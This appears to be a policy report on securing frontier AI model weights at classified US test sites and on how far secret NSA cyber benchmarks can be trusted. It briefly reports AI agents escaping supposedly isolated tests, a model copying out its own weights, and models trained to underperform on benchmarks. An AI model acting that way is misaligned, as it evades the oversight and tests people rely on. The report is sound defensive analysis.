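Links of 10 Gbit/s are common inside data centres. At that speed, a thief would finish copying the weights long before a security officer who reads the logs every morning could notice. At 10 Mbit/s, the officer would have nine mornings to catch the theft, and at 100 kbit/s, hundreds of mornings.

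RAND lists a hardware limit on outgoing data among its SL4 measures, and Thiergart and colleagues would put one around every system that can read the weights. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker who controls a machine can switch off a software limit. A hardware limit would work even if nobody noticed the theft.

A limit of 100 kbit/s would hardly affect a team that only reads text. A token takes up about four bytes, so the link could carry about 3,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 500 people reading at normal speed. In a 30-day test, a thief using the whole link would get about 32 gigabytes, or 3% of the weight file, which is too little to run a model. Storing the weights at half a byte each, which reduces quality somewhat, would only raise that share to about 6%.

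RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first view when the model is large and its output is text, and the second when the model is small or staff need to export a lot of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model much bigger than its outputs. A cyber test that sent copies of whole hard disks across the boundary would soon reach the limit, but the site could avoid this by putting the practice network on the same side of the boundary as the model.

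A limit on outgoing data doesn't protect everything. A 256-bit encryption key would cross a 100 kbit/s link in under three milliseconds, so anyone who had obtained the encrypted file another way could still steal the key. The 32 gigabytes could also hold about 8 billion tokens of the model's answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation.

A limit on the network does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. One terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone, which a fast port can fill in about a quarter of an hour. If the thief then travels for a day, the weights have moved at an average of about 93 Mbit/s, more than nine times as fast as over the 10 Mbit/s link. At an air-gapped site, the rules on drives, ports and bags therefore matter at least as much as the network.

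### From delivery to destruction

The US government has not published a procedure for handling weights at a test site, but one can piece together a careful procedure from RAND's security levels, the draft SL5 standard and what is known about Los Alamos.

Before delivery, the developer encrypts the file and sends the key with a different person or by a different route. The locked cases and armed escort that Vox described at Los Alamos would deter a robber, but encryption also protects the weights if the drive is lost, since it is useless without the key. RAND expects encrypted transport at SL2 and above. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the limited link.

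The site's staff then have to bring the file across the air gap without letting anything harmful in. In 2008 an infected flash drive, plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East, spread malicious code to classified US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. So staff should first plug the drive into a separate machine and check the file there. A matching hash doesn't show that the file was harmless when it left the developer, and files in some common weight formats can run hidden commands when opened. A cautious site would accept only formats that contain nothing except numbers.

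Instead of carrying drives further inside, staff can use a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. In a simple version, a fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. If the detector is inside, staff can send in weights and updates, and no software fault can make that fibre carry anything out. RAND's 2026 design relies on diodes. A diode does not stop malicious content travelling in the permitted direction, so the checks are still necessary. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools for spotting hostile data are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

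Once loaded, the weights should stay in as few places as possible. The draft SL5 standard puts them in a "weight enclave", a small isolated part of the network containing only the machines that need to read them. Nothing runs there unless staff have tested and signed it, and nobody may write code there interactively. Red teamers change their tools every day, but they can keep those tools outside the enclave and send questions in through a narrow interface, as long as they don't need to change the model itself. If they want to train it further on solved examples, staff must first test and sign each new training program, which uses up more of the 30 days.

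Encrypting the weights on disk does not protect them while the model is running, because the chips need them in readable form. An administrator of the host computer might be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip first proves to whoever holds the key that it is genuine and running the agreed software, then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The security company Irregular has published a white paper with Anthropic on running models this way. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked security needs, placing confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

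The chips now on sale do not yet fully protect the weights. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection partly depends on a secure area in the ordinary processor beside them, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and manufacturers do not promise that the hardware will withstand a physical attack. This is a serious gap at a classified facility, where the most plausible thief is someone with physical access to the machine.

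People remain an important part of the protection. The draft standard requires two authorised people to be present in the most secure areas at all times, and two to approve sensitive operations on the weights. RAND's experts disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. A government site has the advantage of the official clearance process. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier vetting scheme as the closest private companies can get to that process, but they doubt it is enough.

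Staff should log every access, but a log helps only if the administrators it covers can't edit it. RAND recommends using hardware to protect the monitoring logs at security level 4 (SL4) and above. The logs may contain secret questions, so the developer can't check them and has to rely on the government's word that nothing unusual happened.

The end of the test is the least documented stage. Returning the drive that held the weights is hard because a drive that has been connected to a classified computer normally becomes classified too. The site could destroy it instead, and the NSA's manual on destroying storage devices calls for grinding solid-state drives into particles about two millimetres across. The weights may also be in backups and temporary files on dozens of machines. If every copy was encrypted, erasing the key makes them all useless, provided that nobody kept a second key. Uncleared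 staff from the developer can't watch any of this, so the developer would get at most a certificate that it was done.

The testers may want to keep their copy of the weights so they can repeat a disputed measurement, compare a later version with it, or study how an attacker could misuse the model if someone steals it from the developer. These are good reasons, but the longer they store the file, the more time somebody has to steal it.

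### Rules written for papers and ordinary software

Officials accredit SCIFs under Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical standards, which cover features such as walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing. For computers that hold national security information, agencies follow CNSSI 1253 to select protective measures from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. The Impact Level 6 requirements also draw on both documents. The Energy Department has its own orders for rooms and computers used for Restricted Data.

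These rules were written for people who read papers, hold conversations and use ordinary office software. For example, under the alarm standard for SCIFs, guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if staff lock the secret material in approved containers when they leave, but only five if it stays out in the open. A cluster of AI chips can't go into a safe at night, so it should fall under the five-minute rule. At 10 Gbit/s, a one-terabyte model takes 13 minutes to copy, so guards who arrived after 15 minutes would be too late, while guards who arrived after five would find the thief with about 40% of the file.

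The rules also base protection on how secret the information is, and a commercial model's weights are company property that usually isn't legally classified. The weights are protected at a classified site mainly because they share a computer with classified questions. A network approved for Secret information may be adequate for the questions but also hold a model that a foreign intelligence service would value more than almost anything else on it. The site's physical security and clearance requirements don't reflect that value unless the agency and the developer agree on extra measures.

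Thiergart and colleagues think that SL5 may need an updated version of Directive 705, with supplements for AI data centres. Their own draft adaptation replaces government clearances with company vetting and lets a company's chief security officer approve the facility. A private company can therefore use the draft, but approval from its own officer gives weaker assurance than approval from an outside inspector. SCIF rules require armoured, alarmed conduits for unencrypted cables that leave the secure area, and the draft also requires them for encrypted traffic from the enclave.

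Others have begun to look for the gaps. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats AI data centres as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value, and lists capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft, draws on experience with supercomputers, whose design influenced AI data centres. That background is close to the situation at Los Alamos. RAND researchers have also outlined ways to enforce better security at AI companies, including a programme through which the government would authorise developers for federal use. None of this work has yet produced an accreditation rule for a room that holds frontier weights.

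### What the White House requires

Executive Order 14409 requires only "appropriate" safeguards for government access, including confidentiality and nondisclosure. The White House did not define "appropriate", name a security level, or say whether access means a copy of the weights or a connection to the developer's servers. The order also does not require the government to delete anything when the 30 days end.

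It also creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. If an agency lost a developer's weights, the developer would need a separate contract or another law to claim compensation. The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps. Press accounts of it mention a high-security environment and access logs, but not destruction.

NSPM-11 followed on 5 June, three days after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. The text is less forceful, telling the defence, energy and intelligence leaders and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint security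 research that companies can't undertake alone, and better protection of data centres. The memorandum also mentions distillation attacks. If carried out, these measures would mostly improve the security of the developer's own copy of the weights.

For the government's systems, the memorandum requires standard methods for testing AI systems, including high-security ones, and a joint strategy that sets baseline AI security practices. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to produce both, and White House officials review them before any publication. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never be public.

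Two other provisions of the memorandum affect how many copies exist and how long they last. Agencies must start exchanges of AI models for shared work, "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separate secure networks, which may require more copies. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that service members depend on. A developer could protect a test copy with a key that expires after 30 days, but it could hardly do so with a model in military use. A copy that moved from testing into daily work would therefore lose that protection, which gives developers a reason to insist on separate copies for the two purposes.

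### Is a government copy safe?

The separation of networks seems to have worked in a recent attack that reached the NNSA. In July 2025 hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers around the world. The Energy Department said the attack affected a very small number of its systems. Bloomberg reported at the time that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the hackers were not known to have taken any sensitive or classified information. Microsoft blamed groups that included two linked to the Chinese government. The attack shows that the nuclear agency's connected office systems were vulnerable, but it is only weak evidence about its classified networks, which the hackers may not have been able to reach or may not have tried to reach.

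The agencies that hold the best hacking tools have a worse record of protecting secrets. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing attack tools from the NSA. The WannaCry attack used one of them to spread around the world in May 2017, disrupting British hospitals and other organizations. The public has never learned how the group got the tools. Also in August 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home secret material over two decades. Prosecutors put the total at about 50 terabytes. No public evidence shows that the Shadow Brokers got their tools from him.

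The CIA also lost its hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017. RAND's survey of attacks cites press reports on both agencies' losses. A CIA review concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, and that the agency had not noticed until WikiLeaks published. The review found that staff shared administrator passwords and that controls on removable drives were ineffective. A jury convicted a former CIA engineer, Joshua Schulte, over the leak in 2022.

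These people took mostly code and documents, not AI models, and the agencies have had years to improve their controls. But the CIA's upper estimate of the amount taken would be enough for 34 models of a trillion parameters. An air gap didn't prevent this kind of loss because the thief already had access to the isolated network. Senator Warner's disputed claim about Mythos and classified systems would, if true, suggest that such networks can also be weak against an intruder who has got inside.

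Isolation also has to keep the model from getting out. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated commercial tests reached real systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that some had broken into real companies only weeks before the White House finished its framework. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider, but their first draft has no measures specifically against it.

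Even a well-guarded government copy adds to the total risk, because the developer keeps its own. If *p* is the chance that someone steals the developer's copy in a given year, and *q* the chance that someone steals the government's, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

provided that the two are independent. Suppose that *p* is 5% and *q* is 1%. The total is 5.95%, so the government's copy adds about one percentage point. If the developer improves its security until *p* is also 1%, the total is 1.99%, and the government's copy accounts for half the risk. These percentages are invented, since nobody has good estimates, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A government copy adds relatively little while developers are at SL2 or SL3, and becomes a larger share of the problem as they approach SL5. A site that tests models from five developers adds a further concern,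 because a single insider could take all five.

The length of time a copy stays in the facility is easier to control than *q*. A 1% chance of theft over a year is about 0.08% over 30 days if the risk is spread evenly. The risk is probably higher during delivery and installation than on an ordinary day, but a copy kept for a year still gives an insider about twelve times as many days to steal it as a copy kept for 30 days. Deleting the copy on time could therefore reduce the risk more than a costly improvement that halves the chance of theft on any given day.

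## How far can results that stay secret be trusted?

The security that protects a model's weights from theft also prevents outsiders from seeing the test results. Neither the NNSA nor the NSA has published a score from a classified test of a frontier model, and the public doesn't know which models the NSA has found to be covered. Customers, legislators and rival companies have to rely on what the agencies tell them. How far they can trust it depends on what the secrecy protects and on who could notice a mistake.

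### What secrecy protects

The tasks in a cyber benchmark show which attacks the government knows how to look for. Hickok (2026) criticizes the June order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If a published benchmark had many tasks about web browsers and none about the controllers that run water pumps, a foreign intelligence service would learn of the gap and could develop its own models to attack water pumps.

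Publication would also spoil the tasks as a measuring instrument. Language models learn from public text, so a published task and its solution may end up in the next model's training data. Let *p* be the share of new tasks a model can solve, and *c* the share of the benchmark it has already seen with the answers. Its score is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*.

A developer that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could do the opposite and train its model to fail a share *c* of the published tasks. The model would then score (1 − *c*) × *p* but could still carry out similar attacks elsewhere. If *c* is a quarter, a model that can solve 45% of the tasks would score about 59% if it had seen the answers, and a stronger model that can solve 60% would score 45% if it had been trained to fail. With a threshold of 55%, the government would label only the weaker model "covered".

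This is a good reason to hide the tasks, the answers, the threshold and any result that points to a particular weakness, but not the number of tasks in the benchmark, the number of attempts each model gets, whether the testers had a reduced-safeguard version, or how many models they have examined. An adversary who learned, for example, that the NSA gives a model ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would gain almost nothing.

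### The NSA as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists published the most detailed criticism of the benchmark in October 2026. Its author, Mingyan Liu, argues that because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch errors. If the agency wrote a poor benchmark, it would probably repeat the same misunderstandings when judging models by it.

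The order's wording makes it hard to tell how far the two roles overlap. It directs several officials to build the benchmark and set the threshold for the "covered" label, and adds that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA director. Hickok and Liu, like most readers, take this to mean that the director decides whether each model is covered. Read literally, the phrase refers to the threshold, and the order elsewhere leaves it to "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model qualifies. Senator Ted Budd reads the passage as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers. In July the Congressional Research Service listed the roles in developing the benchmark among the things the order leaves unclear.

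One reply is that the NSA has to do both jobs because few others know what the best attackers can do. A separate author would need access to the same secrets. The director must also consult other officials, but they all serve the same administration, and the order neither requires any of them to run the benchmark nor gives them a veto.

The NSA also has an interest in whether a model is labeled "covered", because the label leads to a request for up to 30 days of early access and the agency has said that it wants access to every model. This gives the NSA a reason to favor a low threshold, while White House advisers who worry about delaying releases have a reason to want a high one. The threshold may still be sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether either pressure has affected it.

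### Findings that a developer cannot contest

Christopher Koopman complained about a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest, and Breaking Defense also quoted him as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order gives developers no right they could enforce in court. Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models scored, but thinks staff without clearances may not.

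The administration's best answer is that the label carries no penalty and doesn't stop a release. This is less reassuring now that the government has restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the restrictions in August. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that customers may turn to Chinese models if American ones seem subject to a "black-box" process. The restrictions came before the framework was finished, and the public record doesn't connect them to the label, so they show that the government is willing to restrict models but not that the label leads to restrictions.

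A right of appeal would help developers more than the public, because it would correct false alarms but not missed dangers. A wrong "covered" verdict can delay a developer by up to a month, which gives the developer a reason to object. If the NSA wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the developer would have no reason to complain and might not know about the mistake.

### What Congress and the public can check

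Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety testing and environmental permitting, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or journalists can eventually see the records.

The comparison with car crash tests is weaker than it looks, because publishing a cyber test could help an attacker. Congress also doesn't need the order to let its intelligence committees ask for classified briefings or its appropriations committees withhold money, but a committee has to know enough to ask. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of the five senators whose letter asked the administration to clarify its current policy on limiting access to advanced models. They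 sent it on the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, so it isn't evidence that anyone had refused to brief them, but a senator in his position was still asking about the basic policy two months after the order.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold properly classified ones. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, the legal non-profit that sued over the framework, asked four agencies other than the NSA for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It requested fast processing because models are already going through the review and, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the value of the records "is measured in weeks". If the suit succeeds, the public should learn the framework's rules, but probably not how any model scored.

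### A weak test and a strong one look the same

When a test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it was done well. The testers might have installed the model badly, given it too few attempts, or written tasks whose answers were wrong. When a benchmark is public, other researchers run it and some find such mistakes. A classified benchmark has far fewer readers, and they may all work for the agency that wrote it.

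In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, 20 are dangerous. Two tests each wrongly flag 5% of the harmless models, but the stronger one catches 95% of the dangerous models and the weaker one catches 40%.

| | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test | 1 | 76 | 1.3% |
| Weak test | 12 | 76 | 13.6% |

A customer who hears only that a model passed, and thinks the strong and weak tests are equally likely to have been used, should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 13 in 165, or about 8%, down from 20% before the test. The chance would fall much further if the customer knew that the test was strong. Customers could work out which test was used from a published list of verdicts, but only slowly, because the strong test flags 23 models in 100 and the weak one flags 12. After ten models, the expected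 difference is about one flag.

One likely weakness is specific to AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, says that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made along the way. In a cyber test that checks only whether the model returned a hidden string, a model that completed nine stages of an attack and failed at the tenth would score the same as one that failed at once, even though an attacker could supply the missing stage. Good testers would read the full record of each attempt, but outsiders can't know whether the NSA's testers do.

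The NSA protects the networks a dangerous model would attack, so a bad test would harm the agency itself. It also has internal reviewers with clearances. Both points count in favour of trusting its results, but the agency would probably discover a missed danger only after an attack, and the public might never learn that the model had passed the test.

### The halt in CAISI's reports

The public lost one source of comparison in June. According to a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the new order into effect. The report's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said CAISI was still evaluating models internally. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston,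 neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

The same people disagreed about the motive. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies told the administration that CAISI was important and should keep its power. In May, the White House had also told the centre to take down its announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

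Some of the affected work had little need for secrecy. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models that CAISI evaluated in September 2025 and May 2026 and repeat such tests. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited both evaluations in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, and credited the centre with exposing significant security flaws that businesses needed to know about (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, and he asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

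CAISI's pause in publishing reports has outlasted its stated reason and looks more like a policy. A short pause was defensible while officials were choosing a secret threshold, because a government report on how well a model performed at hacking might have hinted at where they would set it. But in August the White House said the framework was complete, and Congress began asking about the missing reports. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and two months later the Associated Press found that CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

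Silence also makes it impossible to judge the centre's work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, credit Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The documents don't show whether CAISI found less or found a good deal and passed it on privately. Finding less would be unsurprising, since CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer includes a loan and puts the figure at about $15 million for 2026.

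### CAISI and the White House

The centre's independence weakened in the same year. Its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost the job in April after four days, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

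Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The feud with Anthropic suggests that officials could also use a finding against a company the president dislikes. Others argue that proximity to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and money. That argument has some force, because independence is of little use to a body that nobody consults. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model in June, days before the government forced it offline, and CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

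Test results are harder to trust when the testing body both answers to the White House and publishes nothing than when only one of these is true. Outsiders could check a White House office's published methods and scores for signs of interference, and they could at least assume that an independent body had no reason to distort the results it kept secret.

Responsibility may soon move again. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report to him and his chief of staff on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments push model safety further into national security, where officials expect discretion and secrecy,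 at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, if Congress passed it, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. This would make it harder for a president to dissolve the centre or quietly sideline it. But the act would help outsiders judge the centre's results only if it also required the centre to publish some of them.

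### What could catch a mistake

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit or university-run bodies with long-term government sponsorship. She names four candidates: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have cleared staff, secure rooms and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

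An assessor of this kind could rerun part of the benchmark, read the records of attempts, and notice a faulty installation or a task with a wrong answer. It could also check that the NSA treated two companies alike. Skilled people who work for neither the developer nor the NSA would then have reviewed the secret tasks. The proposal's weakness is that FFRDCs are independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre, and Liu presents the existing working relationships as an advantage. An assessor whose contract depends on the agency it is checking may hesitate to call the benchmark poor, though using two assessors with different sponsors would reduce this problem. If an assessor did criticise the benchmark in a classified report, the public wouldn't find out. The checking would also use some of an already tight 30-day window.

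Her second proposal is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to covered models. A company that met the criteria but was turned down would then have grounds to complain, so publishing them would expose favouritism in the choice of partners, but it would not correct a wrong score.

Unclassified summaries are the easiest option. The senators asked for something similar when they requested an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary. A summary could state how many models the NSA tested in a year and how many it found to be covered, how many tasks and attempts it used, whether it had reduced-safeguard versions, and whether anyone outside the agency reviewed the method. Readers could then spot weak testing, such as a benchmark of 30 tasks with one attempt at each, which would be a poor basis for any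 verdict. They couldn't tell whether the tasks were well chosen, and the agency would be writing its own summary. Even so, having to disclose each year that it gave models only one attempt would give the agency a reason to allow more.

Developers know best how their models should behave, so their cleared employees would be good at finding a botched test. If a model scored far below its usual level because someone had formatted the prompts wrongly, an engineer from the company would probably notice the mistake within minutes. But the same engineer would have little incentive to report that the testers had missed a dangerous ability. Access also risks contamination, because someone who has read the secret tasks may later unintentionally steer training towards or away from them. Relying on developers' cleared employees also favours large companies, since a small developer may have none.

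Regular reports to congressional committees would help them detect misuse of the system more than errors in the measurements. A committee could ask why the NSA labelled one company's model and not a competitor's similar model, or whether the White House had asked for a different result, and compare the answers from year to year. Few members or staff could judge whether a hacking task was realistic, although they could ask the Government Accountability Office to hire people who can. The public would learn little directly, because members can't repeat what they hear in classified sessions. When a senator speaks publicly, as Warner did about Mythos, an unnamed official may contradict him, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

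An open test of the same ability gives outsiders some evidence. A civilian body could build hacking tasks that resemble the secret ones in kind and difficulty, run them on the same models, and publish the scores. A cleared official would then compare the models' ranking on the open test with their ranking on the secret one. If the tests had nothing in common, the chance that they would put five models in the same order is 1 in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 1 in 120, so agreement would be good evidence that both measure something real. The official could announce the agreement without revealing a task. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, since the secret benchmark might be faulty or might measure an ability that the open one misses. Agreement wouldn't show that the threshold was in the right place, and neither test would catch a model that deliberately underperformed on both. The open tasks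 would also leak into training data, so the testers would have to keep replacing them.

Someone independent would have to run the open test. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. AISI publishes some of its findings and has more money than CAISI, but it depends on American companies for access. CAISI already has agreements with five developers and is still testing their models, so the most direct way to start would be to let it publish again.

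## Are there enough secure sites for an emergency?

The United States can probably handle classified tests in an ordinary month, when one or two models need testing at a time. It probably couldn't test ten models in the same week in an emergency. Agencies publish very little about how many tests they could run, so both judgements are based on a few public figures and calculations that use assumed inputs.

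### What would count as an emergency

Emergency demand here means that several developers' newest models need classified tests within days, and need retesting after each fix. Suppose attackers use an AI model to shut down a gas pipeline by a method that officials had thought no model could carry out. By that evening, the government wants to know whether other developers' best models, including unreleased ones, can do the same. The developers then change their models or safeguards, and the government wants to know whether the changes worked.

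The repeats add up quickly. If each fix has probability *q* of working, the average number of tests per model, counting the first, is

1 + 1/*q*.

When half of all fixes work, that comes to three tests per model, or thirty tests for ten models.

The closest example of such an emergency came in June 2026. Within two weeks, officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, let a small group of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and agreed to vet OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6 one by one, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The public record doesn't show how much testing took place in classified facilities.

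### How many tests would run at once?

The number of tests in progress equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each test takes, a rule that queueing theorists call Little's law. If developers bring 24 models a year and each test takes the full 30 days that the June order allows, the average number in progress is

(24 ÷ 365) × 30 ≈ 2.

The figure of 24 is an assumption, but it is close to CAISI's past pace of about 23 evaluations a year. The centre carried out 40-odd evaluations in the 21 months from its first agreements to May 2026, though probably few of them were classified.

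Models don't arrive for testing at even intervals, so places for two would sometimes be too few. If developers released models independently, five or more tests would be in progress only about 5% of the time, so a government with places for four models would seldom keep a developer waiting.

In an emergency, models don't arrive for testing independently, because one event sends in many together. If five developers each sent two models in the same week, there would be ten to test. A planner who assumed independent arrivals would expect ten tests at once on about one day in 21,000, or once in almost 60 years, and would see no reason to prepare.

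The next table shows how long it would take to test ten models if officials cut each test to a week. It leaves out the time developers need to make fixes.

| Models the government can test at once | One test per model | Three tests per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 4 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 1 week | 3 weeks |

Nobody outside the government knows which row is most accurate. Outsiders can't tell from the number of evaluations CAISI completed, because that depends partly on how many models developers brought, and CAISI might have been able to do more.

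### How much computing would the tests need?

The computing load of a cyber test depends on four inputs: the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each task, the length of an attempt, and the deadline. The number of attempts that must run side by side is

(tasks × attempts × hours per attempt) ÷ hours available.

If a test has 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and eight hours per attempt, one model needs 16,000 hours of running time. To finish in a week, or 168 hours, the site must keep about 95 attempts running at once, day and night. Testing ten models in the same week would require about 950 simultaneous attempts.

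All four inputs affect the answer in the same proportion, so doubling the tasks has the same effect as doubling the hours. The length of an attempt matters most because it has the widest plausible range. A sensible benchmark might have between 50 and 500 tasks, a tenfold range. An attempt can take ten minutes if the model only has to find a flaw in a short program, or several days if it has to get through a large network, a range of several hundredfold.

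Turning attempts into chips takes two more assumptions. Allow 20 chips for each installed copy of a trillion-weight model, ten to hold the weights and ten for the text it is working on, and suppose that each copy can serve eight attempts at once. For tests that must finish in a week:

| Length of an attempt | Attempts side by side, one model | Attempts side by side, ten models | Chips for ten models |
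|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 24 | 240 | 600 |
| 8 hours | 95 | 950 | 2,400 |
| 24 hours | 286 | 2,860 | 7,200 |
| 72 hours | 857 | 8,570 | 21,600 |

Testers could reduce the load by stopping work on a task once the model has solved it. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the average number of attempts, up to a limit of ten, is

(1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰) ÷ *p*.

If testers stop at the model's first success and make at most ten attempts per task, they need an average of about two attempts when the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 50% and about eight when it is 5%. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of task would need about five attempts per task instead of ten, which halves the load. But the testers learn less about how reliably the model succeeds, and they have to run the attempts one after another. Ten eight-hour attempts take 80 hours, which still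 fits in a week.

Adding machines can't shorten a test below a certain length. Testers usually look at the first results, improve the tools they have given the model, and try again, so each round has to wait for the one before. Five rounds of eight-hour attempts take at least 40 hours, and five rounds of three-day attempts take at least 15 days, however many chips are available.

### Machines with suitable chips

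Under these assumptions, testing ten models with eight-hour attempts would use nearly all of the 2,560 AI superchips in the government's Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos for a week. Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer built mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AMD processors, enough for even the longest attempts in the table.

Raw numbers overstate what these machines could do, because a model won't necessarily run on the chips a site has. According to a May 2026 New York Times report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), the newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, and a shortage of them had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified cloud networks from testing or using those versions. Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but also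 works on the previous generation, which includes Venado's Grace Hopper chips, so Venado might be able to test Mythos but not OpenAI's model. El Capitan uses AMD chips, so a developer that has written its software for Nvidia chips would first have to adapt it, which would be hard to do in the first week of a crisis.

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy more of the new Grace Blackwell chips and supporting infrastructure. As of May, Congress had not yet approved the money, and the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. The chips need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. The Philadelphia Inquirer expected a significant delay even if the money came immediately, because cloud companies can't quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified work.

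Amazon, whose classified clouds host most of the AI models that intelligence agencies run, has the largest published plan. In November 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the US government. A rack of 72 Blackwell processors draws about 120 kilowatts, so if we allow two kilowatts per processor to include cooling, 1.3 gigawatts could power about 650,000 of them. The ten-model test would need 2,400, less than half a per cent of that. But the total includes GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive but unclassified government work, so the classified share is smaller. Amazon planned to break ground in 2026, so probably little or none of the new capacity is running yet.

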